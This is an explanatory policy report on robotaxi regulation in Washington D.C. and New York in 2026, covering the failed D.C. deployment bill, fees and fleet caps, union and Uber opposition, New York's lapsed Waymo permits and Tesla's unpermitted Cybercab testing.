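The April report's researchers found that driving jobs had not disappeared in cities where self-driving cars already operated, according to WTOP's *As DC weighs robotaxis, new report looks at how driverless vehicles could* (2026). That is weak reassurance, because they wrote most of it in 2024, when Waymo carried paying passengers in only a few cities.

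### Allen's bill of May 2026

Allen introduced his own bill on 1 May with fellow council members Brooke Pinto and Matthew Frumin. The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would have created a three-year deployment permit. To apply, a company would have needed 180 days and 250,000 miles of testing in the city, $5 million of insurance for each car, and plans for emergencies such as power cuts. Allen wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in San Francisco, where a blackout had stranded Waymo's cars.

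DDOT could refuse a permit to a company that posed an "unreasonable risk to public safety". Allen defined that as a greater risk of injury or death than a human driver of average competence. This standard is modest, but it is hard to apply to a company that has driven only a few hundred thousand miles locally.

The bill was unclear about when service could begin. Allen's covering letter described a permit that would let companies offer rides with up to 200 cars before 2028, but the bill's text allowed them to launch an app-based service only from 1 January 2028. Lawyers and witnesses relied on the text and called the bill a moratorium on paid rides.

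Greg Rogers, in his newsletter Innovation Majority, called the D.C. proposal the most comprehensive and complex deployment bill he had seen from any American city or state. The law firm Sidley warned in *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that only very rich companies might be able to afford the fees, and noted that a human-driven ride-hail service pays $5,500 in application fees.

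### The campaigns for and against

Waymo was preparing for a bill before one existed. Early in the year it stepped up its lobbying at city hall, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026), and got 1,500 residents to contact officials there, by Masley's count. In June it made its case in a local newspaper, the Washington Informer, in an article under its own name, *Navigating the Future* (2026). It then held a joint event with the newspaper, which Collins covered for the Informer in *Waymo, The Informer Conduct Conversation About Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Collins later covered the bill's failure for the same paper.

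Uber opposed the bill, arguing that it could give Waymo a de facto monopoly, as AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns* reported. Uber instead wanted D.C. to require hybrid networks, which combine human drivers and robotaxis. A Star-Telegram article described the choice between hybrid and driverless-only apps as a question of "who pays rent to whom".

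The committee heard both sides, including many unions and companies, on 13 July. The hearing took ten hours, with testimony from more than 80 people and organisations, according to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). Allen told the committee that D.C. would "set precedent for a lot of other cities" (Axios, *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis*, 2026).

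Fischer and Reinstein (2026) report in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* that the bill drew support mostly from industry witnesses, business groups and community groups. Many supporters disliked the fleet cap, the per-mile tax and the wait until 2028. Unions, drivers and some advocacy groups opposed the bill over safety and the loss of work for the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers. Fischer and Reinstein work for Holland & Knight, a law firm with a practice in autonomous transport.

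The unions asked for different things. The Teamsters (2026) testified alongside 32BJ SEIU and Local 689 of the Amalgamated Transit Union, and called on the council to reject the bill. Bill Davis, president of Teamsters Local 639, said it would benefit nobody outside "Silicon Valley billionaires". The Machinists (IAM Union, 2026) opposed the bill "as written", saying it lacked protection for existing drivers and the local economy, and asked for amendments. Allen could try to satisfy the Machinists by amending the bill, but the Teamsters were unlikely to accept any version of it.

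Other groups wanted to change the bill rather than block it. James (2026), writing for the Sierra Club in *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit*, accepted that robotaxis could make travel safer and more accessible, but wanted the bill to do more about congestion, transit and privacy. The Institute for Progress' *Testimony* proposed a cap of at least 600 cars. Pombo, in *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, wanted deadlines to stop DDOT from "dragging its feet for years". The Institute and Pombo's think tank both favour faster adoption of new technology.

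### The revised text of 9 November

Allen said at the hearing that the council would spend the summer working with stakeholders to refine the bill. He unveiled the new version on Tuesday 10 November, two days before the committee voted.

The most detailed account of the bill comes from Rogers, who campaigns for robotaxis. After an earlier D.C. event on robotaxis, he urged his readers to lobby their council members and thanked Waymo for making the event possible. He describes the bill's clauses in specific terms, including changes that Waymo would have disliked.

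| Provision | May version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cap | 200 cars per company, which DDOT could raise after approving a plan | 200 per company and 800 citywide, with a new law needed for more |
| Entry fees | $1 million to apply and $5 million on approval | $15,000 to apply and $750 per car |
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Testing before a deployment permit | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |
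| Late decisions by DDOT | Written explanation and a longer permit | Automatic approval |
| Notice of a crash | Within 8 hours for any injury, death or property damage | Within 12 hours for injury, death or damage above $1,000 |
| Stop orders | Notice, time to respond and time to correct the problem | Immediate stop if there is an imminent threat to safety |
| Liability | Company is the legal driver, and customers keep the right to sue | Same |
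| Wheelchair access | An app that disabled people can use | Accessible cars by 2032 at the latest, and 20% of each fleet by 2034 |
| Remote operators | No specific limits | City may limit hours, set a ratio of operators to cars and require a driving licence |
| Drivers' right to organise | None | Right to organise and bargain collectively |

The stop order was an improvement in safety oversight. Under the May procedure, DDOT would have had to write to a company it considered dangerous, wait for a reply and allow time for repairs before it could suspend the permit. The company could then have appealed, and if the appeals office failed to hold a hearing within 90 days, the suspension would have lapsed. A fleet with a serious software fault could have kept driving during most of this process.

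Automatic approval is a riskier change. It addresses Pombo's complaint, and DDOT's record explains why companies wanted it. But if the department missed a deadline because it had too few staff, it would also have had too little time to study the application. The immediate stop order would have provided some protection, but only once the cars were on the road.

Allen wanted to spare injured people long disputes over whether the software was defective, so both versions of the bill treated the company as the car's driver for liability purposes. The May version also presumed that the automated system was in control if it had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash, but put this presumption in a section on privately owned cars. According to Rogers, the November version applied the presumption to commercial fleets and replaced the rest of that section with a study.

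### What it would cost to enter the market

Under the May version, a company would have paid $6 million before its first paid ride, whether it ran 200 cars or 20. Under the November version, a company with 200 cars would have paid

$15,000 + (200 × $750) = $165,000.

That is a fall of more than 97%. For each car in a full fleet, the entry cost drops from $30,000 to $825.

The change matters even more to a small company. A company with 20 cars would have paid $300,000 per car under the May version and $1,500 per car under the November version. Uber's warning about a Waymo monopoly was therefore a fair criticism of the May version, which charged Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, the same fixed sum as a start-up. It was a much weaker criticism of the November version, which limited each company to 200 of the 800 cars allowed.

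Lower fees might have brought in more competitors with their own apps, which a human-share rule would not have done. Waymo might still have been the only robotaxi operator for a while, since Zoox is the only other company actively testing in the city.

The per-mile fee would have become the main cost. If each of 200 cars drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would drive 10.95 million miles a year and owe about $1.64 million at 15 cents a mile, or $821,000 at 7.5 cents. Over a three-year permit, the per-mile fee and other fees would total about $10.9 million under the May version and $2.6 million under the November version.

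Allen's revision also cut the money for displaced drivers, a change that got much less attention than the lower fees. The May version reserved half of the revenue, after administrative costs, for training and education for ride-hail drivers. The November version gave retraining a quarter for the first three years and then nothing, with the money going to transport for disabled people instead. In the example, the maximum retraining money from one company's first year falls from about $3.8 million to $247,000. Administrative costs would come out first, and a few officials' salaries could use up much of what was left.

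### A charge on every mile

Allen intended the per-mile fee to stop companies from sending empty robotaxis around the city. DDOT had worried about this for years. According to a D.C. government account of its work on self-driving cars, a 2020 study for DDOT predicted that the cars would increase the miles driven in the city and recommended incentives for shared rides. D.C. has little land for depots, and Dock worried that companies might charge and maintain their cars in Maryland or Virginia and drive them back empty. That would also put the depot jobs outside the city.

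Both versions applied the fee to every mile, with or without a passenger. If half of a car's miles are empty, as nearly half of Waymo's are in California, a 15-cent fee comes to 30 cents for each mile with a passenger. Cutting the empty share to a quarter would reduce that to 20 cents. This would save the company 40 cents on a four-mile trip, or 20 cents at the November rate.

The charge gives companies a small incentive to park idle robotaxis. A robotaxi circling at 12 miles an hour would owe $1.80 an hour under the May version and 90 cents under the November version. Either amount is probably less than the price of an hour's parking downtown, so a company might still find it cheaper to keep an idle car driving.

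Business and community groups wanted a fee per trip instead of a mileage charge, according to Fischer and Reinstein. That would have been worse for congestion, because companies would have paid nothing when their cars drove around empty. The Institute for Progress had a better objection, that the mileage charge should cover all ride-hailing so that human drivers' empty miles would count too.

The council could also have charged more for empty miles alone. The May version already required companies to report their miles in separate categories for carrying passengers, driving to a pick-up and everything else, so DDOT would have had the data to charge a higher rate for the last category.

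With a cap of 200 cars per company, none of this would have changed D.C.'s traffic much. Sidley noted that the city has more than 300,000 registered vehicles. A robotaxi drives much more than a private car, but even if each one counted as five, 800 robotaxis (four companies at the cap) would add the equivalent of 4,000 cars, or about 1.3%. The fee's design would have mattered more if a later council had raised the cap.

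### Disabled riders and accessible cars

Allen wrote in his covering letter that robotaxis could serve people with disabilities better than existing services do. That depends on the disability. A blind rider can use an ordinary robotaxi if the app works with a screen reader and the rider can find the car. A person who can't get out of a wheelchair needs a vehicle with a ramp and a way to secure the chair.

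Both groups had a stake in the bill. The American Foundation for the Blind submitted its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) to the committee, and the Institute for Progress cited testimony from blind riders. Uber's argument that some passengers need a driver's help also applies to both groups.

The May version of the bill required only an accessible way of ordering a ride. The November version would have required companies to start adding wheelchair-accessible robotaxis by 1 January 2032. If such a car entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, companies would have faced an earlier deadline, 18 months after D.C.'s Department of For-Hire Vehicles certified this. By 2034, accessible cars would have had to make up 20% of each fleet.

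These dates were a compromise between unfairness to blind riders and unfairness to wheelchair users. Requiring accessible cars from the first day would have made blind riders wait for a vehicle that companies did not yet have, but the 2032 deadline would have let companies spend years running a public service that some wheelchair users could not ride. The city was also supposed to eliminate the gap in waiting times for wheelchair users across all for-hire services, including taxis and Uber, which might have helped more people sooner if the city had found a way to do it.

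### Bargaining rights in the same bill

The most unusual part of the November version would have given ride-hail drivers the right to organise and bargain collectively, which they lack under federal law. Contractors who repair self-driving cars or maintain their charging equipment would have had the same right. Rogers called the combination unprecedented for a city. Massachusetts has given app drivers bargaining rights, but separately from any decision on robotaxis.

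Allen had clear reasons to try it. Drivers were going to bear much of the cost of robotaxis, and higher pay would help them sooner than a retraining course. Unions would have had a new group of workers to recruit. The Machinists and 32BJ already support the union for app drivers in Massachusetts, and both had opposed the May version. The offer had less for the bus and train workers of Local 689, although half of the bill's revenue would have gone to public transit.

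However, bargaining rights do not directly protect drivers from losing rides to Waymo. A drivers' union could negotiate with Uber about pay, but it would have no say over how many robotaxis Waymo runs. If the union won higher pay, robotaxis would gain a price advantage, as Uber warns in its white paper.

The fleet cap would have limited that danger. Waymo's national figures imply about 125 rides per car per week, so 800 cars could provide only about 100,000 rides a week at that rate, however expensive Uber became. Even if each robotaxi displaced four drivers, as Uber estimates, 800 would displace about 3,200, or 9% of the 35,000 gig workers that opponents wanted to protect. The cap and the bargaining rights therefore made more sense together than alone. However, a future council could still have raised the cap, leaving drivers with a contract but fewer rides.

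D.C.'s law would not apply in Maryland or Virginia, so companies could avoid the rights for maintenance workers by putting their depots there, as Dock feared they would.

The combination looks bad for Uber, which would have faced a new competitor and a drivers' union at the same time, while Waymo had no drivers to bargain with. Rogers's account of the text mentions no human-share rule, which is what Uber had asked for.

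### Why paid rides would have waited until 2028

Lewis George and other critics said the council was rushing. Rogers calculated that paid service was unlikely to begin before 2028 even if the bill passed in 2026. Even after the mayor signed the bill and the 30-day congressional review ended, the law would not take effect until an approved city budget covered its costs. DDOT would then have 60 days to publish applications for driverless testing and 225 days to open applications for deployment permits.

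If the council had found the money quickly and the law had taken effect on 1 March 2027, companies could have applied to test by 30 April and to carry paying passengers by 12 October. If DDOT had then taken 90 days to decide, as in the May version of the bill, it would have issued the first passenger permit on about 10 January 2028. If funding had been delayed until the budget year that starts on 1 October 2027, that permit might not have come until August 2028.

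A company could have done the driverless testing during the 225-day wait. To finish 75,000 miles in the minimum of 90 days, it would have had to drive about 833 miles a day. At 12 miles an hour, that is roughly 69 hours of driving a day, or about ten hours for each of seven cars. Waymo could easily have done this. A smaller company could have used fewer cars and taken longer.

The May version required more miles, 250,000 over 180 days, or about 1,389 a day, but companies could drive them with a person at the wheel. Sidley objected that this meant covering every public road in D.C. an average of 165 times. The November requirement would have meant covering each road an average of 49 times. Either total would be enough to show whether a car could cope with the city's motorcades and road closures, but not to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

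### The vote of 12 November

Janeese Lewis George, the Ward 4 council member and now mayor-elect, had set out her objections four weeks earlier in a statement reproduced by the local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *JLG*. She wrote that D.C. was "facing a jobs crisis" and called it irresponsible to rush legalisation when AI was expected to displace workers. She asked the council to "get this right and not rush Waymo legislation this year". She also said that D.C. should lead in welcoming new technology.

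Allen had made almost the same argument before he introduced the bill, telling an interviewer, "I'd rather get it done right than get it done fast." He had also warned that robotaxis would replace local drivers and send fare money to companies in California. By November he thought his caps, fees and testing rules had dealt with enough of these concerns to go ahead, but he had not persuaded enough of his own committee.

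The reported objections were mostly about work. Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, described a debate among activists and council members over job losses and public safety. Allen had cut the retraining money, and his colleagues had two days to consider a new system of bargaining rights, both of which probably hurt the bill's chances.

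### The study, the unions, Uber and the election

DDOT's late study explains much of the timing. Because Allen waited for it, the council did not hold a hearing until July 2026, after Lewis George had become the likely next mayor. An earlier study might not have produced a law, since council members in 2022 would have had much less evidence from other cities, but it would have allowed a hearing on McDuffie's bill in 2025. The report also made no recommendations, which left the council to settle the hard questions by itself in an election year.

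The unions had more influence on the substance. Allen's new provisions on bargaining rights and remote operators responded to the kind of objection the unions had raised in July. Lewis George's case against the bill was about jobs. The unions had made the same argument all year, and it prevailed. That doesn't prove that they changed anyone's vote, because a council member in a city losing jobs could reach the same view without them.

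There is less evidence that Uber decided the result. Its main public argument was about monopoly, which appears in neither Lewis George's statement nor Collins's summary of the debate. Allen made monopoly less likely in the November version and still lost. Uber probably helped defeat the bill by dividing the industry, since council members could hardly treat opposition as anti-business when the largest ride-hailing company also opposed the bill. Uber also gained time for its partners to catch up with Waymo, but it did not get the human-share rule.

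The election probably had its greatest effect on the vote itself. McDuffie, who had proposed the more permissive bill, was one of the two leading candidates for mayor and lost to Lewis George. The committee voted nine days after the general election. Supporting the bill would have meant binding a new mayor who had just asked the council to wait and whose transport department would have to run the programme. Because the committee was deadlocked, one member's reluctance to do that would have been enough to block the bill.

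D.C. bills expire at the end of each two-year council period, so this one lapses on 31 December unless the council revives it first. Lewis George takes over from Muriel Bowser in January and can veto a new bill. The council would need a two-thirds majority to override her veto. She will also control DDOT, which needs no new law to finish the driverless testing permit it began drafting in 2022.

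## New York: a lapsed testing permit and a withdrawn state plan

New York City has the largest taxi and ride-hailing market in North America, with roughly 856,000 trips a day according to the policy journal Vital City, but it has no robotaxis. As in Washington, the law requires a human at the wheel. But in New York the state decides who may drive and the city licenses the taxis, so a robotaxi company needs the support of both governments. Waymo had setbacks with both in early 2026. On 19 February, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan for robotaxis outside the city, and on 31 March, Waymo's permission to test inside the city expired.

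### State law on the driver, city licences for the taxi

Section 1226 of New York's traffic law, which was not written with robotaxis in mind, forbids anyone to operate a moving vehicle without "at least one hand" on the steering mechanism (New York State Senate, *Control of steering mechanism*).

In 2017 the legislature made an exception for tests. A company could let the car steer itself if the state's motor vehicles commissioner approved, the state police supervised, and the company carried $5 million of insurance, FleetOwner reported at the time. A licensed driver still had to be in the car. Legislators wrote the exception to last one year but have kept extending it.

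New York City added its own testing permit in March 2024. A trained driver must sit behind the wheel at all times, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases Requirements, Opens Permit Applications for Responsible Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024). A company must first get a state permit, then pay the city $5,000 a year, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*.

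Neither permit lets a company charge fares, which also requires a licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. The commission caps the number of for-hire vehicles and sets minimum pay for app drivers. Even if the state removed the human-driver requirement, the commission could keep robotaxis from charging fares in the city, unless the state preempted it. Assembly member Brian Cunningham's bill to legalise driverless cars would preserve that power and, according to Vital City, let the city write its own rules.

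### Eight cars and an empty collision log

Mayor Eric Adams's administration gave Waymo the city's first testing permit in August 2025. It covered eight Jaguars in Manhattan south of 112th Street and in and around Downtown Brooklyn, each with a Waymo specialist in the driver's seat. Waymo drove "thousands" of autonomous miles, submitted ten reports and met the transport department more than 20 times.

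The department said Waymo reported no collisions, according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). Waymo's supporters have emphasized this. Vital City called the test a success that should have led to more cars, a larger zone and evening service.

The record is good but is very weak evidence of safety. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles. Even if "thousands" of miles meant 50,000, an average driver would have about a 90% chance of covering that distance without one. A clean record in Manhattan is somewhat stronger evidence, because driving there is harder than on the average American road. But a specialist was ready to brake the whole time, so the record reflects the car and the specialist together. Data on how often the specialist had to step in would be more informative, but Waymo declined to share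 any findings from the test with THE CITY.

### Who ended the test

Both of Waymo's permits expired on 31 March 2026. The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo*, which draws on New York Times reporting, attributes this to Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, who "declined to renew" the city's permit. The Transport Workers Union, which had called on the city to stop the testing, gave its members a similar account.

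Another part of the explanation is that the state law allowing testing was due to expire on 1 April. Legislators were still negotiating the budget that would extend it, and without a state permit Waymo could not have used a city one. In April the company was hoping for an extension and said it would review its New York operations once the extension came.

The New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C A. 10008--C* (2026), the budget act for transport, granted the extension, moving the expiry date to 1 April 2028. The city was then free to give Waymo a new permit but has not done so. A spokesman for the transport department had already said in April that any decision on self-driving cars would "center workers and their well-being". It is unclear whether Waymo has formally applied again. The company can still drive its cars by hand in the city to collect data.

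### Hochul's plan for the rest of the state

Hochul had proposed a much larger plan in January. New York State's memorandum on her budget bill describes a pilot programme for the "limited deployment" of driverless for-hire cars outside New York City. The motor vehicles commissioner would have approved or rejected each company. Companies would have had to pay $1 million and show at least $5 million in financial security, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026).

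It would also have had to show local support, as defined by the commissioner. In a February memo, *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), a group of civic organisations objected to leaving that definition to a state official. They wanted the law to require a resolution from the town board, city council or other local body.

The pilot would have been short. Its rules would have taken effect one year after enactment and expired on 1 April 2028. If Hochul had signed the budget on 1 April 2026, companies would have had 12 months to get approval and run a service, and any delay in the budget would have shortened that time by the same amount. A million dollars is a lot to pay for less than a year in Rochester or Buffalo, but it makes more sense if the company expects an extension. The history of the 2017 testing law would have given Waymo good reason to expect one, and it gave the drivers' organisations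 equally good reason to doubt that the pilot would be temporary.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that launching outside New York City would be "an opportunity to grow more fans", according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Bhairavi Desai, who runs the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, thought the plan was really about the city. She argued that Waymo would hardly be satisfied with "a couple of cars in Rochester", and that upstate drivers who lost their jobs would come to the city for work.

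The city's vehicle cap would prevent those drivers from adding their own cars, though they could get licences and compete to rent existing ones. Her argument about Waymo's intentions is stronger, because "outside New York City" included suburbs such as Yonkers, where robotaxis could have operated up to the Bronx border.

The plan had supporters, especially upstate. Jeremy Cooney, the Rochester Democrat who chairs the Senate's transportation committee, called it "a real opportunity". Kevin Schwab of CenterState CEO, a business group, argued that robotaxis could fill gaps in places too spread out for good public transport. Some disability advocates also supported it.

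### Five weeks from proposal to withdrawal

Governors of New York have unusual power over the budget, and what they put into it generally becomes law in some form. But Hochul withdrew this item in her 30-day amendments, a governor's last chance to revise the budget proposal before the two chambers of the legislature respond. Her spokesman, Sean Butler, said that after conversations with stakeholders, including legislators, "it was clear that the support was not there".

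The speed of the withdrawal surprised people on both sides. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) quotes political strategist Jack O'Donnell as saying that dropping one's own initiative at this stage seemed "almost unprecedented". Assembly member Karines Reyes, who opposed the plan, said she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss it. She assumed the governor was hearing from people outside the legislature.

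Reyes and Senator Luis Sepúlveda, both Bronx Democrats, had already introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. It would require a human to be "actively driving" every for-hire vehicle, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and went to the Senate's transportation committee in late January. Sepúlveda told Streetsblog Empire State that he was not against the technology and would be open to job training for drivers who lost work. He also recalled that companies such as Uber had once promised not to harm existing drivers.

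### What happened to the medallions

A yellow cab in New York needs a medallion, a permit that the city issues in limited numbers. Owners can sell or lease their medallions, so for decades drivers relied on them for retirement income as well as work. Prices rose above $1 million, and many drivers borrowed heavily to buy one.

Uber and Lyft then entered the market without medallions. Uber registered its cars under the rules for black cars, which passengers book in advance. In 2015 the city considered limiting the number of these cars. In response, Uber added a "de Blasio Mode" to its app, named after the mayor, that warned riders of 25-minute waits. The proposal failed, and the number of Ubers eventually passed 80,000.

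Medallion prices fell below $200,000. A driver who had bought one for $1 million, using $100,000 of savings and a $900,000 loan, would then have owed about $700,000 more than the medallion was worth, and would have been earning less to repay the loan. Some of the lending was predatory. Several drivers killed themselves. In 2021 drivers and their supporters went on hunger strike for debt relief, and the city agreed to back restructured loans.

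Mamdani, then a member of the State Assembly, took part in that hunger strike. Before the permits lapsed he had taken no official position on robotaxis, but The Independent's *Robotaxis could be coming to New York City* reports that he wanted policy to be "focused on the drivers". A mayor with that history might not see a small trial of a new kind of taxi as harmless. Uber also started small, and it had enough customers to fight back by the time the city seriously tried to limit it.

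Drivers also have more to protect than they did ten years ago. The Alliance credits its members with winning the city's pay standard, its vehicle cap and protection from unfair dismissal by the apps. In the commission's 2024 survey, 81% of for-hire drivers worked at least 32 hours a week and 80% had no other source of income. Drivers who depend on one job and have already seen it collapse once are likely to oppose a pilot that part-time drivers in Phoenix might ignore.

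Waymo seems to have underestimated this. In late 2025 it offered the governor a $20 million fund for displaced workers in return for legalising robotaxis, according to the New York Times. Vital City calculated that this would give each of the city's 180,000 licensed drivers a one-time payment of $111. The fund would be enough to buy 100 taxi medallions at $200,000 each.

Vital City suggests requiring each robotaxi to have an existing medallion, bought or leased from its holder, with the city issuing no new ones. Medallions for a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would cost $200 million, which Waymo could afford. Gale Brewer, a member of the City Council, has proposed something similar in a bill, Int. 94.

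The idea has some appeal as compensation because payments would grow with the number of robotaxis, and it would also cap the fleet. But the money would go to current medallion holders, and thousands of medallions belong to fleets and to lenders that foreclosed on drivers. More than 80,000 people drive for the apps in a typical month and own no medallion. Vital City proposes putting owner-drivers first in line and charging a fee on each robotaxi ride to help the app drivers. Without such a fee, the scheme would compensate some people hurt by the last disruption by taking work from app drivers, who did not cause it.

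### The Alliance, the transit union and the Guild

Labour organisations all welcomed the end of Hochul's plan, but they oppose robotaxis for different reasons.

The Taxi Workers Alliance claims about 28,000 members. It has fought Uber for years over pay and dismissals, and it makes a similar case against Waymo. Desai argues that neither the city nor the state has policies ready, so companies that roll out "their gadgets" now would shape the rules.

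Few of the Transport Workers Union's bus and subway workers would lose work directly to a taxi company. They are probably concerned that a legislature that accepts driverless taxis will more readily accept driverless buses. Robotaxis could also take passengers from public transport. This gives the union a reason to oppose even a well-funded compensation scheme for taxi drivers, which would not help its own members.

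The Independent Drivers Guild claims to represent more than 80,000 app drivers, nearly three times the Alliance's membership, but it is not a union. Khafagy (2025), in *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations*, reported that Uber has given the Guild significant funding since it began. Neither Uber nor the Guild has disclosed how much.

Khafagy's article is about a city bill that would have stopped apps from removing drivers without just cause. The Alliance helped draft the bill and the Guild opposed it, arguing the bill would replace the Guild's own appeals process with a weaker one. Under the existing process, Uber made the final decision on eligibility. The Guild's president, Brendan Sexton, denied that Uber's money had influenced its position and accused the Alliance of serving medallion owners who wanted to lease cabs to dismissed Uber drivers. Desai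 called the Guild "irrelevant".

The two organisations agree on robotaxis. The Guild backs a statewide ban and has circulated a petition to stop even testing, according to 6sqft's *Hochul nixes robotaxis outside NYC*. Michele Dottin, the Guild's director of driver education, told News 12 that drivers would suffer from "even one autonomous vehicle".

The ban the Guild wants would apply to Uber's robotaxis as well as Waymo's, which suggests that Uber isn't simply using the Guild to keep Waymo out. If a human must actively drive every for-hire vehicle, the hybrid networks that Uber wants everywhere else would be illegal in New York. A group simply acting for Uber would more likely ask for a human-share rule. However, a ban would do Uber almost no harm while it has few robotaxis to deploy. Drivers in the Guild have their own obvious reason to want a ban, so the Guild's position would make sense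 with or without Uber's money.

The drivers' side has changed less than Uber has. In 2017 a lobbying group for upstate taxi and limousine drivers, which was worried about Uber, asked the state to ban self-driving cars for at least 50 years (Fortune, 2017).

### What the lobbying money paid for

Uber and Waymo both had legislation before Hochul in 2026. The spending figures below cover January to June and come from preliminary state data reported in Jefferson (2026), *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*.

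| Organisation | Reported lobbying | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Affordable Rates, backed by Uber | $12.7 million | Almost all on advertising and other expenses in a campaign about car insurance |
| Uber | $10.3 million | $9.1 million to Citizens for Affordable Rates, about $1.2 million on its own lobbyists and expenses |
| Waymo | $1.1 million | Its campaign to bring robotaxis to the state |

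Adding the first two rows counts $9.1 million twice. Without the overlap, Uber and the group it backed spent about $13.8 million, mostly on a campaign to make it harder for people injured in car crashes to sue. Uber wanted the change because it would lower the cost of insuring its rides. The legislature passed two of the three parts Hochul had proposed.

Outside the insurance group, Uber spent $1.2 million, about the same as Waymo. Of that, $219,373 went to lobbyists and $953,903 to expenses, mostly advertisements. It is unclear how much of this spending, if any, concerned robotaxis.

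Uber got most of what it wanted and Waymo did not, and Jefferson notes that these outcomes matched the spending. The timing weakens that comparison, because Hochul dropped the robotaxi plan on 19 February, before more than four of the six months of spending. The two campaigns also faced very different opponents. The main group against the insurance changes was the trial lawyers' association, which spent $715,000, while Waymo faced organised drivers in a state where a Democratic governor needs labour's support.

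Waymo has also spent heavily on lobbying. THE CITY reported in September 2025 that the company had spent more than $3 million lobbying city and state officials. The Next Web's lower figure, at least $1.8 million since 2019, covers only state lobbying.

### Whether Uber worked against the robotaxi plan

Uber had a motive to oppose the plan, which would have let Waymo start service in cities where Uber has drivers but no robotaxis. Uber also had exceptional access to the governor. The insurance group's political committee spent $11.97 million supporting Hochul's primary campaign, in addition to its lobbying, and Uber's chief executive is one of her donors. In January, her press office sent Streetsblog talking points on the insurance plan with an Uber spokesman still copied on the email.

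All of that evidence concerns insurance. Streetsblog called the withdrawal "welcome news" for Uber, but that doesn't show Uber asked for it. In New Jersey there is a draft from Uber's lobbyist, and in Washington its policy chief publicly argued against the bill. Nothing comparable has emerged for Hochul's robotaxi plan. The closest link between Uber and the withdrawal is the Guild's campaign, which is only an indirect connection.

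Uber's interests could also have mattered indirectly. Hochul had put both proposals in the same budget bill, with robotaxis in Part E and the insurance changes in Part EE. The insurance changes were already controversial, and a fight with labour over robotaxis could have made the whole bill harder to pass. Hochul may have cared more about the insurance changes and dropped the robotaxi proposal to protect them. Uber would then have benefited without saying anything about Waymo. This is speculation, but it explains the unusually early withdrawal at least as well as a secret request from Uber would.

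Lobbyists in New York have to report the bills and subjects they work on, so Uber's detailed filings for January and February could show whether its lobbyists discussed Part E, though probably not which side they took. Until such evidence appears, the fairest conclusion is that Uber had the means and motive to oppose Part E, and that opposition from drivers and legislators would have been enough to force its withdrawal without Uber.

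### Tesla's Cybercabs, which need no permit

While Waymo was without a permit, Tesla began driving its Cybercabs around the city without asking for one. Reporters noticed the gold two-seaters in late August and early September 2026. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) described a person in the driver's seat, a steering wheel and Texas number plates. Nobody outside Tesla seems to know how many there are.

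The city's transport department also learned of Tesla's Cybercabs by seeing them on the road. It then contacted Tesla and decided that the company needed no permit. The department's spokesman, Vincent Barone, said Tesla was testing a Level 2 system, whereas Waymo's is Level 4. The Cybercab is therefore legally an ordinary car with driver assistance in New York.

A cyclist would have trouble telling Waymo's tests from Tesla's, since in both a company employee sits at the wheel while software steers an experimental taxi through traffic. Yet Waymo needed two permits and had to report to the city, while Tesla doesn't have to tell the city anything. The rules depend on what the company expects the person in the seat to do, and the less capable system gets less scrutiny. Tesla can collect data and train staff in New York without a testing permit, and apply for one only when it wants to call the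 system autonomous. It has been advertising for "AI safety operators" in Queens and Buffalo at $25 to $30 an hour.

The city has a reasonable case. Thousands of New Yorkers own cars with similar driver assistance, and requiring a permit for each would be absurd. The person in the Cybercab is also legally the driver. But a rule could easily distinguish private owners from a company testing a prototype taxi with paid staff, and require the company to register the cars and report crashes, whatever automation level it assigns to the software.

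New York's hand-on-wheel law, section 1226, exempts approved tests of autonomous technology. If the Cybercab's system is not autonomous, as Tesla's classification implies, the law applies in full, and on its plain wording the Tesla employee must keep a hand on the wheel whenever the car is moving.

*Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) compares Tesla's actions in New York with Uber's arrival there. Bruce Schaller, a transport analyst who studied Uber's growth in the city, suggested that Tesla might be trying to build a constituency to "overwhelm the regulators". Tesla will need customers to do that, and it is not offering rides in New York yet. If it did, the taxi commission's rules would apply. Waymo responded by calling for a "rigorous framework", which would bring Tesla under the rules that Waymo has already had to follow.

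### Where things stood in December 2026

No company can legally run a robotaxi anywhere in New York State. State law now allows supervised testing until April 2028, but Waymo would need a new city permit to resume testing in New York City.

Some legislators have tried to revive the upstate idea on a smaller scale. In May, Senator Patricia Fahy introduced a bill to allow driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028, according to LegiList's *S 10473* (2026). The area includes the streets around the State Capitol, where legislators could try the cars. Assembly member John McDonald introduced what appears to be the matching bill in the other chamber. Neither bill left committee, nor did the proposed ban. All of these bills lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December, so both sides will have to reintroduce them.

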